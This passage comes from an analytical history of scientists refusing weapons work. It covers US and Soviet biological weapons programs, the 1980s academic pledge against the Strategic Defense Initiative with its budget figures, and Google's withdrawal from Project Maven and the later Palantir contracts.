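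Detrick also made weapons work look like a normal career. By late 1968 its scientists had published 1,375 papers in the open literature, and Vogel describes how supporters cited that number to present Detrick as a good member of the scientific community. A biologist there could build a reputation and later return to a university.

Many others contributed without thinking of themselves as weapons researchers. In *Research and Development in (C)BW*, Leitenberg (1984) argues that governments seldom need to force scientists into such work, because grants, jobs and fellowships steer them towards it. He quotes Ernst Chain, who shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin and in 1968 defended British biologists funded by Porton Down, Britain's counterpart to Detrick. Chain saw little connection between warfare and basic research on the poison ricin or the enzymes that nerves depend on. Leitenberg answers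 that nerve gas kills by blocking those enzymes, and that purifying ricin is a first step towards making it artificially. Someone who reasoned as Chain did could sign a pledge against weapons work and continue the same research.

The Soviet weapons program was a far more severe test of professional norms. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that the Soviet Union had a program to make weapons by genetic engineering before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, although it was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. The program was under way in February 1975, when biologists from many countries met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for the new techniques. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive work had gone on since the treaty began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies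 for Fighting Infectious Diseases*.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, describes the recruiting in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). The agency was supposedly civilian but did much of this work. He estimates that it employed around 30,000 people at its height. It offered young scientists good pay and well-equipped laboratories. By his account, a KGB officer told him early on that the treaty banned such weapons but that the Americans were surely cheating too. Alibek had reasons to dramatize his story after he moved to the United States, but other former employees have described similar methods.

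Soviet scientists could not organize a public refusal, so we can infer little from their case about how American biologists would respond to an open request. It does show that a determined government can find all the staff it needs despite an international ban and a widespread professional taboo. Vladimir Pasechnik, the insider who hurt the Soviet program most, directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work to British intelligence. His institute could replace him, but the Soviet government then had to answer British and American questions about a program it had always denied.

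## Pledges, applications and budgets in the Strategic Defense Initiative

The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is easier to study than the biologists' pledge of the 1980s, whose signers left no count of the grants they turned down. Organizers of the SDI pledge counted signers by department, SDI officials announced how many proposals they had received, and Congress recorded the president's budget request each year and the amount it approved.

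### What SDI wanted from universities

In the fall of 1984 the Pentagon's SDI organization opened an Office of Innovative Science and Technology to fund research at universities and small businesses. Its director, James Ionson, presented the program to university representatives on March 29, 1985. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist who circulated the pledge in her department, described the terms in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986). Applicants sent in a short "white paper" describing research in one of 17 areas, and the office asked for full proposals from those it liked. Individual grants covered a brief introductory period, after which the researcher had to fit into a larger program or consortium. Campus research would generally be unclassified, but officials kept the option of classifying it later.

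Ionson apparently wanted academics' political support as well as their research. He told university researchers at a meeting in March 1985 that academics would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected in June that MIT "will not be so used". Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that in 1988, shortly before leaving his post, Ionson dismissed the idea that his office had been partly a way to win campus support as "absolute garbage". Gray's version is more believable. He gave it within three months of the meeting, and he had reason to avoid a quarrel, since SDI by then paid for about a quarter of the research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

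Gray and the president of Caltech also protested when the SDI organization used their institutions' names for a research consortium that only a couple of their professors had joined. The organization changed the wording, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. The two presidents won this small change before the pledge had spread.

### The pledge and its signers

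The pledge began as two petitions. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, wrote one. David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, a postdoc and a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the other and began showing it to professors in mid-June 1985. Physics Today printed the Cornell text, which said that the program's "political acceptance" depended on whether individual scientists took part.

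The organizers later merged the petitions. The signers of the joint text, which the American Physical Society has reprinted, did not want to "give legitimacy to this program". *Interface with the Public*, an ethics guide from the society, points out that if they had only wanted to refuse the money, "that goal could have been accomplished in silence".

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In January 1988, Nadis reported in Science for the People more than 7,000 American signers and over 12,000 worldwide. The American total had therefore grown very little after the first year. Kistiakowsky told Nadis there was not much point in continuing, because few new people were signing and she didn't want to harass those who had already declined.

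Signers of the pledge included 19 American Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry and 57 percent of the faculty in the country's 20 highest-rated physics departments. At Princeton, 75 percent of the physics faculty and 60 percent of the mathematics faculty signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*.

Engineers were more divided. In November 1985, Physics Today reported an estimate by Cornell's director of electrical engineering that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. In Berkeley's computer science division, an assistant professor circulated a petition whose signers also promised to refuse SDI money. *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* lists eight signers, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, two leading theorists of computation. The signers called the program "technically dubious and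 politically unwise".

That phrase combines a professional judgment with a political one, as the main pledge did. In *Discursive Choices*, the historian Rebecca Slayton argues that the boycotters' language both enabled and constrained them, since they challenged military funding of universities while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing institutions. A physicist could sign because they thought the lasers would not work or because they thought the lasers would start an arms race. This probably brought in more people, but a senator couldn't tell from a signature which reason the signer had.

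Few physicists wanted to go further. At the American Physical Society's meeting in April 1986, Charles Schwartz of Berkeley proposed a worldwide "strike" in which physicists would gradually withdraw from all work that contributed to the arms race. Sweet, who covered the meeting for *Physics Today*, reported that the audience met the idea with "more-or-less friendly tolerance".

### The argument over academic freedom

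A university's refusal of SDI contracts would have applied to all its professors, including those who wanted the money. Some opponents at Cornell wanted such a ban. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, believed they gave up the idea because judging research on political and moral grounds would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Cornell instead required researchers to state in their proposals that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name for publicity. At Tufts, the faculty voted to ask the university to turn down SDI proposals, but the president opposed this.

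Even a voluntary pledge troubled some of SDI's critics. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987), Ruina wrote that he had deep concerns about the program's goals but objected to pressing colleagues about whose money they took. He argued that professors depend on one another's judgment of their work, and that this judgment should concern academic merit, not "what cause is just". A junior professor awaiting a tenure vote might well have hesitated to be the only one in the department not to sign.

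In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Siekevitz agreed that organized resistance could harm universities. But he replied that funding had already made research political, because the administration and Congress decided which research to pay for, and that scientists were free to resist and to tell colleagues why. Donald Hicks's remarks at his Senate confirmation hearing in July 1985 lend this reply some support, because they put more pressure on scientists than a colleague's petition does. Hicks, who became undersecretary of defense, said he was not particularly interested in giving Defense Department money to people who were outspoken against the department's aims.

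Another objection was that scientists should not boycott research before anyone knew what it would show. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, declined to sign another anti-SDI statement because he thought a scientist should "await the data". In his Christian Science Monitor column *Against research?*, John Hughes asked why anyone would refuse "mere research" into a shield against nuclear missiles. But SDI was more than an open inquiry, because Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described it as a program meant to lead to a decision in the 1990s on whether to proceed to full-scale development and deployment. The office also listed slower ways of doing the same research.

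### Did SDI run short of scientists?

Ionson's campaign in the spring of 1985 quickly brought in about 3,000 inquiries. By August his office had received close to 2,000 applications from academic scientists, and the Pentagon was soon citing 2,600 proposals. So most of the interest came before the pledge had many signers. Nobody seems to have published comparable later figures, so it is unclear whether applications then fell.

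SDI's academic funding gives a rough idea of how far applicants outnumbered grants. Robert Krinsky, writing in the same issue of *Science for the People* as Nadis, put SDI's funding of academic institutions at $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987, all in 1982 dollars. If the office had divided the 1985 money equally among 2,000 applicants, each would have received $12,000, less than the yearly stipend of a graduate student on an Air Force fellowship. The office must have turned most of them away or made them wait. As in the earlier example of 300 applicants for 100 posts, refusals would have had to remove a large surplus of applicants before any grant went untaken.

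SDI's university funding grew more than fivefold in 1986, the year the pledge gained most of its signatures. It fell by about a quarter in 1987, although SDI's total budget rose. The pledge may have contributed to that fall, but so may a decision to spend more on hardware, and the funding figures aren't enough to separate the two effects. The figures also overstate how many scientists SDI recruited. Kistiakowsky noted that the office had taken over some research from other agencies, and several of the researchers were not told that their sponsor had changed.

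Some people did withhold work. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, left optical computing for medical imaging after 20 years because the military had become so interested in the field. Richard Ruquist quit a well-paid job at Sparta, an SDI contractor, after calculating that the defense would be inherently vulnerable. One Berkeley physicist sent in a proposal, then changed his mind and signed the pledge. Nobody counted how many would-be participants withdrew.

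Researchers who took SDI money often had little interest in missile defense. J.R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, used it to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. For researchers like him, SDI was another source of funds when others were scarce.

The refusals could still have mattered if the replacements were less capable. An SDI spokesman told Nadis in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact", but when asked whether the program now relied on less capable people, he called the question hypothetical. Ionson reportedly said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one, which does not deny that the best had stayed away. Robert Sproull, a former president of the University of Rochester, complained that senior scientists in his part of the country were discouraging many of the brightest young people from joining. Because he supported SDI, his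 complaint carries more weight than the organizers' claims, but he offered no numbers either.

Even a complete university boycott would have affected only a small part of SDI. Allowing for inflation, Krinsky's figures come to about 2 percent of SDI's appropriation in 1985, 5 percent in 1986 and 4 percent in 1987. Companies and government laboratories did most of the rest, and their employees had mostly not signed the pledge. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, made the same point, saying that very little of its research was basic. The pledge probably failed to deprive SDI of labor.

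### Requests and appropriations

The organizers had a better chance of influencing Congress. In October 1986 Kogut said that if the boycotters could slow SDI's growth, legislators would have time to reconsider and would drop the program, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. The table uses the funding history published by the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which later took over SDI's work. Amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. An American fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

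| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation | Share of request cut | Change in appropriation from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% | +40% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% | +100% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% | +14% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% | +13% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% | +3% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% | +8% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 36% | −28% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 21% | +41% |
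| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 30% | −7% |

Congress never gave SDI the full amount the president requested, and over the nine years it appropriated about 74 percent of the requests. The yearly cuts understate the gap because the administration also scaled back its plans. In early 1987 it planned to ask for $37.1 billion for 1988 to 1992. Congress appropriated $18.3 billion for those years, slightly less than half.

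SDI was still a very large program. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts total spending at more than $30 billion. On the ladder of outcomes, these figures suggest a smaller and probably slower program. Judging whether the pledge contributed to that requires looking at the dates and at what else was happening.

### The pledge, the deficit, arms control or technical doubt

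The first two budget cuts came too early for the pledge to have caused them. Congress settled the 1985 budget in the fall of 1984, and the Pentagon's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) describes how the program was adjusting to the cut. Both chambers had voted on their spending limits for 1986 by the end of June 1985, about two weeks after Wright and Gronlund began approaching professors at Cornell.

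The 1987 budget was the first that the pledge could have influenced from the start. Congress's cut to the SDI request rose from about 23 percent to 33 percent, and funding growth fell from 100 percent to 14 percent. If the pledge caused the whole increase in the cut, it cost SDI about half a billion dollars that year. This estimate is generous because several other things changed at the same time. For example, the request was $2 billion higher than the amount Congress had just appropriated, and Congress can cut a larger share of an inflated request without becoming more hostile to the program.

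Another change was the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law of December 1985, which set falling limits on the federal deficit. In March 1986 the Senate Budget Committee voted to cut the president's $311.6 billion defense request by $25 billion, or 8 percent, according to Physics Today. An 8 percent cut to the SDI request would have been about $0.4 billion, but Congress cut $1.6 billion. The deficit limits alone therefore can't account for the cut, although legislators looking for savings usually find it easier to slow a new research program than to dismiss soldiers or close a factory. The limits also can't explain why Congress had cut SDI by 22 percent before the law existed.

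Arms control concerns could have raised or lowered SDI's budget. Opponents feared that the program would undermine the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Supporters said it had brought the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to the negotiating table, and Physics Today called this a "salutary effect" in January 1987. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to trade deep cuts in nuclear weapons for limits on SDI. Both chambers of Congress had voted on their 1987 authorizations by then, so the summit can't have caused that year's large budget cut.

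The end of the Cold War fits the later figures better. Congress made its largest percentage cut in the 1991 budget, which it decided a year after the Berlin Wall fell. It then raised the budget by 41 percent for 1992, after television viewers had watched Patriot missiles fired at Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War. It also passed the Missile Defense Act of 1991, which a speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* called "an enormously important step forward". There is no sign that scientists' willingness to sign pledges swung like this. Fisher (1989), in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto*, complained that Congress was again cutting the program drastically, but the final cut that year was the smallest of the nine.

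Technical doubt is the hardest explanation to separate from the pledge, because it was also a main reason for signing. In 1986 aides to three Democratic senators, William Proxmire, J. Bennett Johnston and Lawton Chiles, interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI. They found nothing to justify officials' talk of "genuine breakthroughs" and attributed changes in the program to technical failures, though SDI's managers could blame budget cuts. A second Senate report, in March 1987, estimated that a defense built in the near term would stop at most 16 percent of Soviet warheads. The senators' best evidence came from people working on the program, and a boycott that emptied the laboratories would have left fewer of them to interview.

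Johnston also praised the outside scientists, saying that he knew of no recent program that had provoked such an outpouring of concern from scientists and engineers, and that they "tore the veil of hype" from SDI. In August 1986 his amendment to reduce the Senate's SDI figure for 1987 failed by a single vote. A modest loss of prestige can matter when votes are that close, but Johnston already opposed SDI's growth, and none of these accounts names a legislator who changed sides because of the pledge.

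Some congressional aides told Nadis that the boycott was the biggest thing so far in the debate. Another said that it "all adds up" but that he could not tell how much the boycott alone had done. Nadis is an unreliable guide to what refusals achieve, because he wrote in the same article that the Göttingen physicists had "completely killed" a West German bomb program, when no such program existed.

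Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, is the most useful witness because he had every reason to play down the pledge. In the fall of 1985 he dismissed its supporters as "only a few diehards". A year later he said that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would very much like to have many of the signers in favor of the program. He was talking about support, not unfilled jobs. His change of tone is fair evidence that the pledge hurt SDI's legitimacy, though it doesn't show how much money that cost.

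### Rival groups of scientists

SDI's supporters organized too. In 1986 Frederick Seitz, a physicist at Rockefeller University, became acting chairman of the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. The committee had about 90 members that spring, about half of them physicists. Its members included John Wheeler, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb with Teller, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. The committee's spokesman, Martin Hoffert of New York University, told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose SDI so early in its research.

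The committee had only ninety names to the boycott's 6,500, but it needed fewer because it only had to give sympathetic senators some eminent scientists to quote. The boycotters had to show that much of the profession rejected SDI. Teller and Bethe were on opposite sides again, as they had been at first over the hydrogen bomb, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate* described a "civil war" among defense scientists. A legislator who wanted to support SDI could find a distinguished physicist who agreed with him, which limited how far any pledge could discredit the program.

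In 1988 a professional society, the American Mathematical Society, finally refused to support SDI. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that about 7,000 members, nearly twice as many as usually vote in its elections, voted on five resolutions. In the first, which passed with 57 percent of the vote, the society declined to lend SDI support or "a spurious scientific legitimacy", and barred its representatives from seeking SDI funds. By two to one, members also agreed that military funding might distort mathematics and urged colleagues to seek more civilian money.

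The resolution bound the society's representatives, but individual mathematicians could still accept SDI grants. Those who voted no or didn't vote had made no promise. The growth of SDI's budget had already slowed before the vote, and the next cut, for 1989, was much smaller than the previous two. The vote may have strengthened doubts that legislators already had, but there was no visible response in the budget.

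### Resignations, advice and the 1987 study

In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day. He publicly explained why he thought the software could not be trusted. A missile defense would have to work the first time, in an attack that nobody could rehearse. Parnas conceded that his own departure would not stop SDI, but he wrote that "there will be no program" if everyone who knew that the shield would be untrustworthy refused to take part.

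That didn't happen, though the software plan did change. In 1986 Worden granted that critics had "correctly estimated the difficulty" of writing a ten-million-line program. He said they had assumed a single central controller, while SDI was now concentrating on a hierarchy in which lower-level computers would make most decisions. This looks like the information route, in which officials respond more to an argument than to a refusal. But the panel that Parnas had left also recommended a less centralized design, so the advisers who stayed may deserve more of the credit. Parnas's resignation made the problem widely known, which may have made it harder to ignore.

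Roy Woodruff, who managed research on the X-ray laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave up his post in October 1985 because Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, were describing the results to top officials too optimistically. He said that staying on would have lent them his "personal technical credibility". He still supported the research and remained at the laboratory, where he said his managers reduced him to an entry-level job.

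Many more scientists criticized SDI without leaving. Over 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences signed an appeal against space weapons in May 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'*. In a 1986 letter, some 2,100 current and former employees of government and industrial laboratories asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Labs, one of the organizers, said that for such people, pledging not to work on SDI would amount to offering to quit. A poll that year found that most physicists opposed deploying SDI but favored laboratory research on it, so the letter was probably closer to average opinion than the pledge was.

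The American Physical Society did not join the boycott. It sponsored a study of directed energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams that would destroy missiles from a distance. Physicists had lost much of their official access during the period covered by Sarah Bridger's history *Scientists at War*, the 1950s to the 1980s. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, so a professional society's study could partly fill the gap.

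Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs chaired the study group, whose members saw classified information. The society expected results in the spring of 1986, but a long government security review helped delay them until April 1987. The group estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. It also doubted that platforms in space could survive an attack. It concluded that, even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective.

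The society's council went further than the study group and advised against any early commitment to deploy parts of SDI. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* reports that supporters of the program accused the physicists of straying beyond their subject. The critics had a point, because the study had not assessed the rockets that the Pentagon planned to deploy first, which would destroy warheads by colliding with them. The lasers and particle beams it had assessed were meant for later, when the Soviet Union would have found ways around the rockets. So the study mainly undermined the promise that an imperfect first system would grow into a good one.

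Congress had a lot of similar evidence besides the study. One Senate aide said that legislators looked at "the sum total of scientific statements", some from people who refused to work on SDI and others from people who worked on it and were worried. The budget doesn't show a separate effect of the study, since the first cut after it, for 1988, was slightly smaller than the one before.

The study was more successful as a forecast than as an influence on the budget. In June 1993, six years after it came out, GAO reported that the directed energy programs still needed a large amount of money and an uncertain amount of time. That year the defense secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and made defense against shorter-range missiles the first priority. The Soviet Union, whose missiles SDI was meant to stop, had dissolved in 1991.

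## Contract records of Project Maven

Companies did most of the work on SDI, and few of their employees had signed the physicists' pledge. In Project Maven, however, Google's employees objected to their company's involvement, and Google left the project. The refusal came from Google's staff, supported by outside academics, rather than from a professional society. When Google's managers gave way, the Pentagon lost an entire supplier. A professional society could not have directly caused that by advising its members.

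### What Google supplied

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software would look for vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories and flag them for a human. Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them it was providing tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data, and that the work was for "non-offensive uses only".

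This description made Google's role sound smaller than it was, since anyone could already download TensorFlow. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book about Maven is based on more than 200 interviews, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Google was to build both the algorithms that would recognize objects in drone video and a map display for soldiers, "a kind of Google Earth for war". The term "non-offensive" was also doubtful, because Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that the program's leaders meant from the start to use AI to target people and objects.

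Before anyone protested, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran Maven day to day, had already failed to recruit the researchers he most wanted, Google's leading groups DeepMind and Google Brain. He settled for Google Cloud, a division that was looking for customers.

Google won the Project Maven work in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that helped conceal its involvement, according to The Intercept. Executives told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

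### The protest of 2018

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew colleagues' attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute. Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reprints their warning that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that more than 3,000 people had signed by April and about a dozen resigned in May. Bloomberg (2018) put the final number of signatures at more than 4,000.

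That same May, academics published *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, a letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC is a campaign group, and the 1,179 people who had signed by June 25 did so as individuals. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and two veterans of earlier disputes, Noam Chomsky and the anthropologist Roberto González. The letter asked Google to end the contract, renounce all military technology and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

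On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that, according to people at the meeting, she said the backlash had been bad for the company. This is unusually good evidence of cause, because a senior executive gave the reason when she announced the decision. It doesn't show how much the academics added, since employees had already been protesting for two months when the academics' letter appeared.

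Hardly anyone withheld labor. The 4,000 signers were just under 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company, and nearly all of them kept working there. In the supply-and-demand example, a withdrawal of 5 percent barely affects staffing. But the employees could hurt Google's reputation among the engineers it hoped to hire, and a $9 million contract was small for a company that took in more than $100 billion a year. The $250 million a year that executives hoped for was more to give up, but Google could still easily afford it.

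The protesters had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it expire instead, so its engineers could work on Maven for another nine months.

### Who did the work next

Google's algorithms stayed in use after Google left Project Maven. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, they supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and another company then maintained them. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, had told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier.

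That company was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle startup. Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven, as Wingfield and Gold reported in *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*. GeekWire adds that Xnor.ai had worked on Maven with another startup, Clarifai. Kraus gives the same account of Apple but doesn't name the startup. The Pentagon lost this second supplier within a year of losing the first, this time because of a takeover and without public protest.

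Larger companies were also doing this kind of work. According to Data Center Dynamics, Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who now investigates military contracts, found that Microsoft had received $30 million for work that began in 2019, and Amazon $20 million for work that began in 2020, to help identify objects in aerial footage. Microsoft and Amazon might have won some of this work even if Google had stayed. Kraus lists Microsoft among the companies that Maven recruited early on, and the academics' letter of May 2018 mentioned similar contracts at both companies.

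AI News (2019), citing Business Insider, reported in December 2019 that the data-analysis company Palantir had taken over Maven. Palantir's main contribution was the map display, the other half of what Google was supposed to build. Manson told Hendrix that when Google decided to leave, Cukor called Palantir and flew out to make his pitch. Over six months, competing with other companies, Palantir built a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System.

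Google's departure made room for Palantir, which wanted the work more and fairly closely resembles the keener rival in Bernard Williams's example of George the chemist. Palantir had sued the Army in 2016 to win a bigger place for its software, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, later called Cukor the "founding father of AI targeting". Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, but a member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

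### Contracts, users and targets

Public records of Maven are incomplete. The Pentagon classifies the budget, and Kraus writes that the program has been exempt from freedom of information requests since shortly after the Google controversy. Poulson says the government erased all record of a $142 million Maven contract that involved Microsoft and Amazon.

The later contracts with Palantir are easier to trace. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024) announced an award of up to $480 million over five years, for which the Army had solicited one bid and received one. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, lists the new ceiling as $1.275 billion and the award as "not competed", because it followed from the earlier prototype. Defense Daily lists another Palantir contract for user licenses.

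| Period | Supplier | Work | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to March 2019 | Google | Object recognition and a planned map display | $9 million | The Intercept |
| Until early 2020 | Xnor.ai, with Clarifai | Analysis of drone imagery | Not published | GeekWire |
| From 2019 | Microsoft | Object recognition | $30 million | Data Center Dynamics |
| From 2020 | Amazon | Object recognition | $20 million | Data Center Dynamics |
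| May 2024 | Palantir | Maven Smart System | Up to $480 million | Department of Defense |
| May 2025 | Palantir | More licenses under the same contract | Ceiling raised to $1.275 billion | HigherGov |
| To September 2029 | Palantir | User licenses, support and hardware | $99.8 million | Defense Daily |

The $1.275 billion ceiling averages $255 million a year over five years, almost exactly what Google's executives had hoped to earn. The match is partly a coincidence, because a ceiling is a limit, not a payment, and Palantir's system does much more than Google had agreed to do in 2017. HigherGov lists two figures for what the government had committed by September 2025, about $293 million and about $329 million. Google's executives were still roughly right about the size of the market.

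Use of Maven also grew quickly. The system had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, over twice as many as in January (DefenseScoop, *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*, 2025). That September, the U.S. Marine Corps announced a license covering every Marine (*Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). By March 2026, every American regional or functional command used the system (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

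Besides flagging objects, the software now combines data from many sources on one map, recommends weapons for a target and helps officers plan the strike, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. These are one official's figures for capacity, and they don't measure how many of the targets were correct. But they describe the kind of use that the 2018 protesters had feared.

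On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), this status gives the system its own line in the defense budget. In the long run, Google's exit appears to have changed only who worked on the project.

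### Did Google's exit slow Maven down?

Defense officials expected Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract to do harm. Robert Work, who had started Maven as deputy defense secretary, said in June 2018 that he was "alarmed" and that the project could easily save lives. Tadjdeh wrote in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that current and former officials feared "disastrous effects". These were forecasts, made within months of the announcement, while Google was still working on the contract.

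Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, was much calmer when he looked back in November 2019. He called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine" and thought it better that it had happened then than on the verge of a war. He said his team was "very pleased with" the products it had received from Google. FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’* quotes no complaint from him about delay or extra cost. But he was sharing a stage with Google's Kent Walker and wanted technology companies to work with the Pentagon again, so he had reason to be polite.

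After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The military had not used Maven in that strike. Its investigation found that the people watching the video had misread a man's ordinary movements over many hours as preparations for an attack. Software that labels cars and people would not have corrected that mistake. The investigators also found that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch. A good detector might have spotted the child. But the team member's argument also assumes that Maven would have been ready for Kabul by 2021 had Google stayed, and he gives no evidence for that in the post, as Kraus quotes it.

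Maven had other problems, which began while Google was still on the project. Special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. Even after improvements, more than half of its detections were wrong. The algorithms had to run on old military computer systems with strict security checks, and many of the intended users didn't want them. Yet Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest.

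Google's departure more plausibly delayed the map display. Google had worked on the project for less than a year when it decided to leave, and Palantir then had to start on a new pilot. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. If Google had stayed and produced a usable display, soldiers might have had one some months earlier, perhaps a year. But Cukor had used Palantir's software in Afghanistan and thought highly of it, so he might have turned to the company anyway.

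Google's departure could have made the product better or worse. Cukor had considered Google the "global A team", but he also came to regard Palantir as the best company for the display. Google never finished its product, so it can't be compared with Palantir's. The contract values don't show whether the Pentagon paid more as a result, because it was buying a small pilot in 2017 and software for much of the armed forces by 2025.

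Google's withdrawal may also have left the Pentagon dependent on one company. According to HigherGov, Palantir received a Maven order in January 2026 without competition because officials believed only one company could provide the product. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the military's main command platform could lock Palantir in "for a decade". If Google had stayed, the Pentagon might have had two experienced suppliers to choose from, or it might equally have come to depend on Google.

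### How long Google stayed away

Google published its AI principles on June 7, 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* (Casilli, 2018) noted that the principles ruled out AI weapons but allowed other military work. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers, describes the limits on weapons and surveillance as concessions to the Maven protest. The campaign has an interest in crediting workers, but the dates support its account.

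That October Google dropped out of the contest for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The missing certifications were a real obstacle. Conger and Cameron had pointed out in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services for secret data while Google did not. Google might well have lost JEDI without any protest, so only part of its withdrawal can be credited to the employees' protest.

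Walker said in November 2019 that leaving Maven had been "a decision focused on a discrete contract", and Google's later conduct supports this. In December 2022, Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). Google was therefore absent from the Pentagon's largest cloud contracts for about four years. Its written pledge against weapons lasted six years and eight months, until February 2025. In 2026, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models for classified work.

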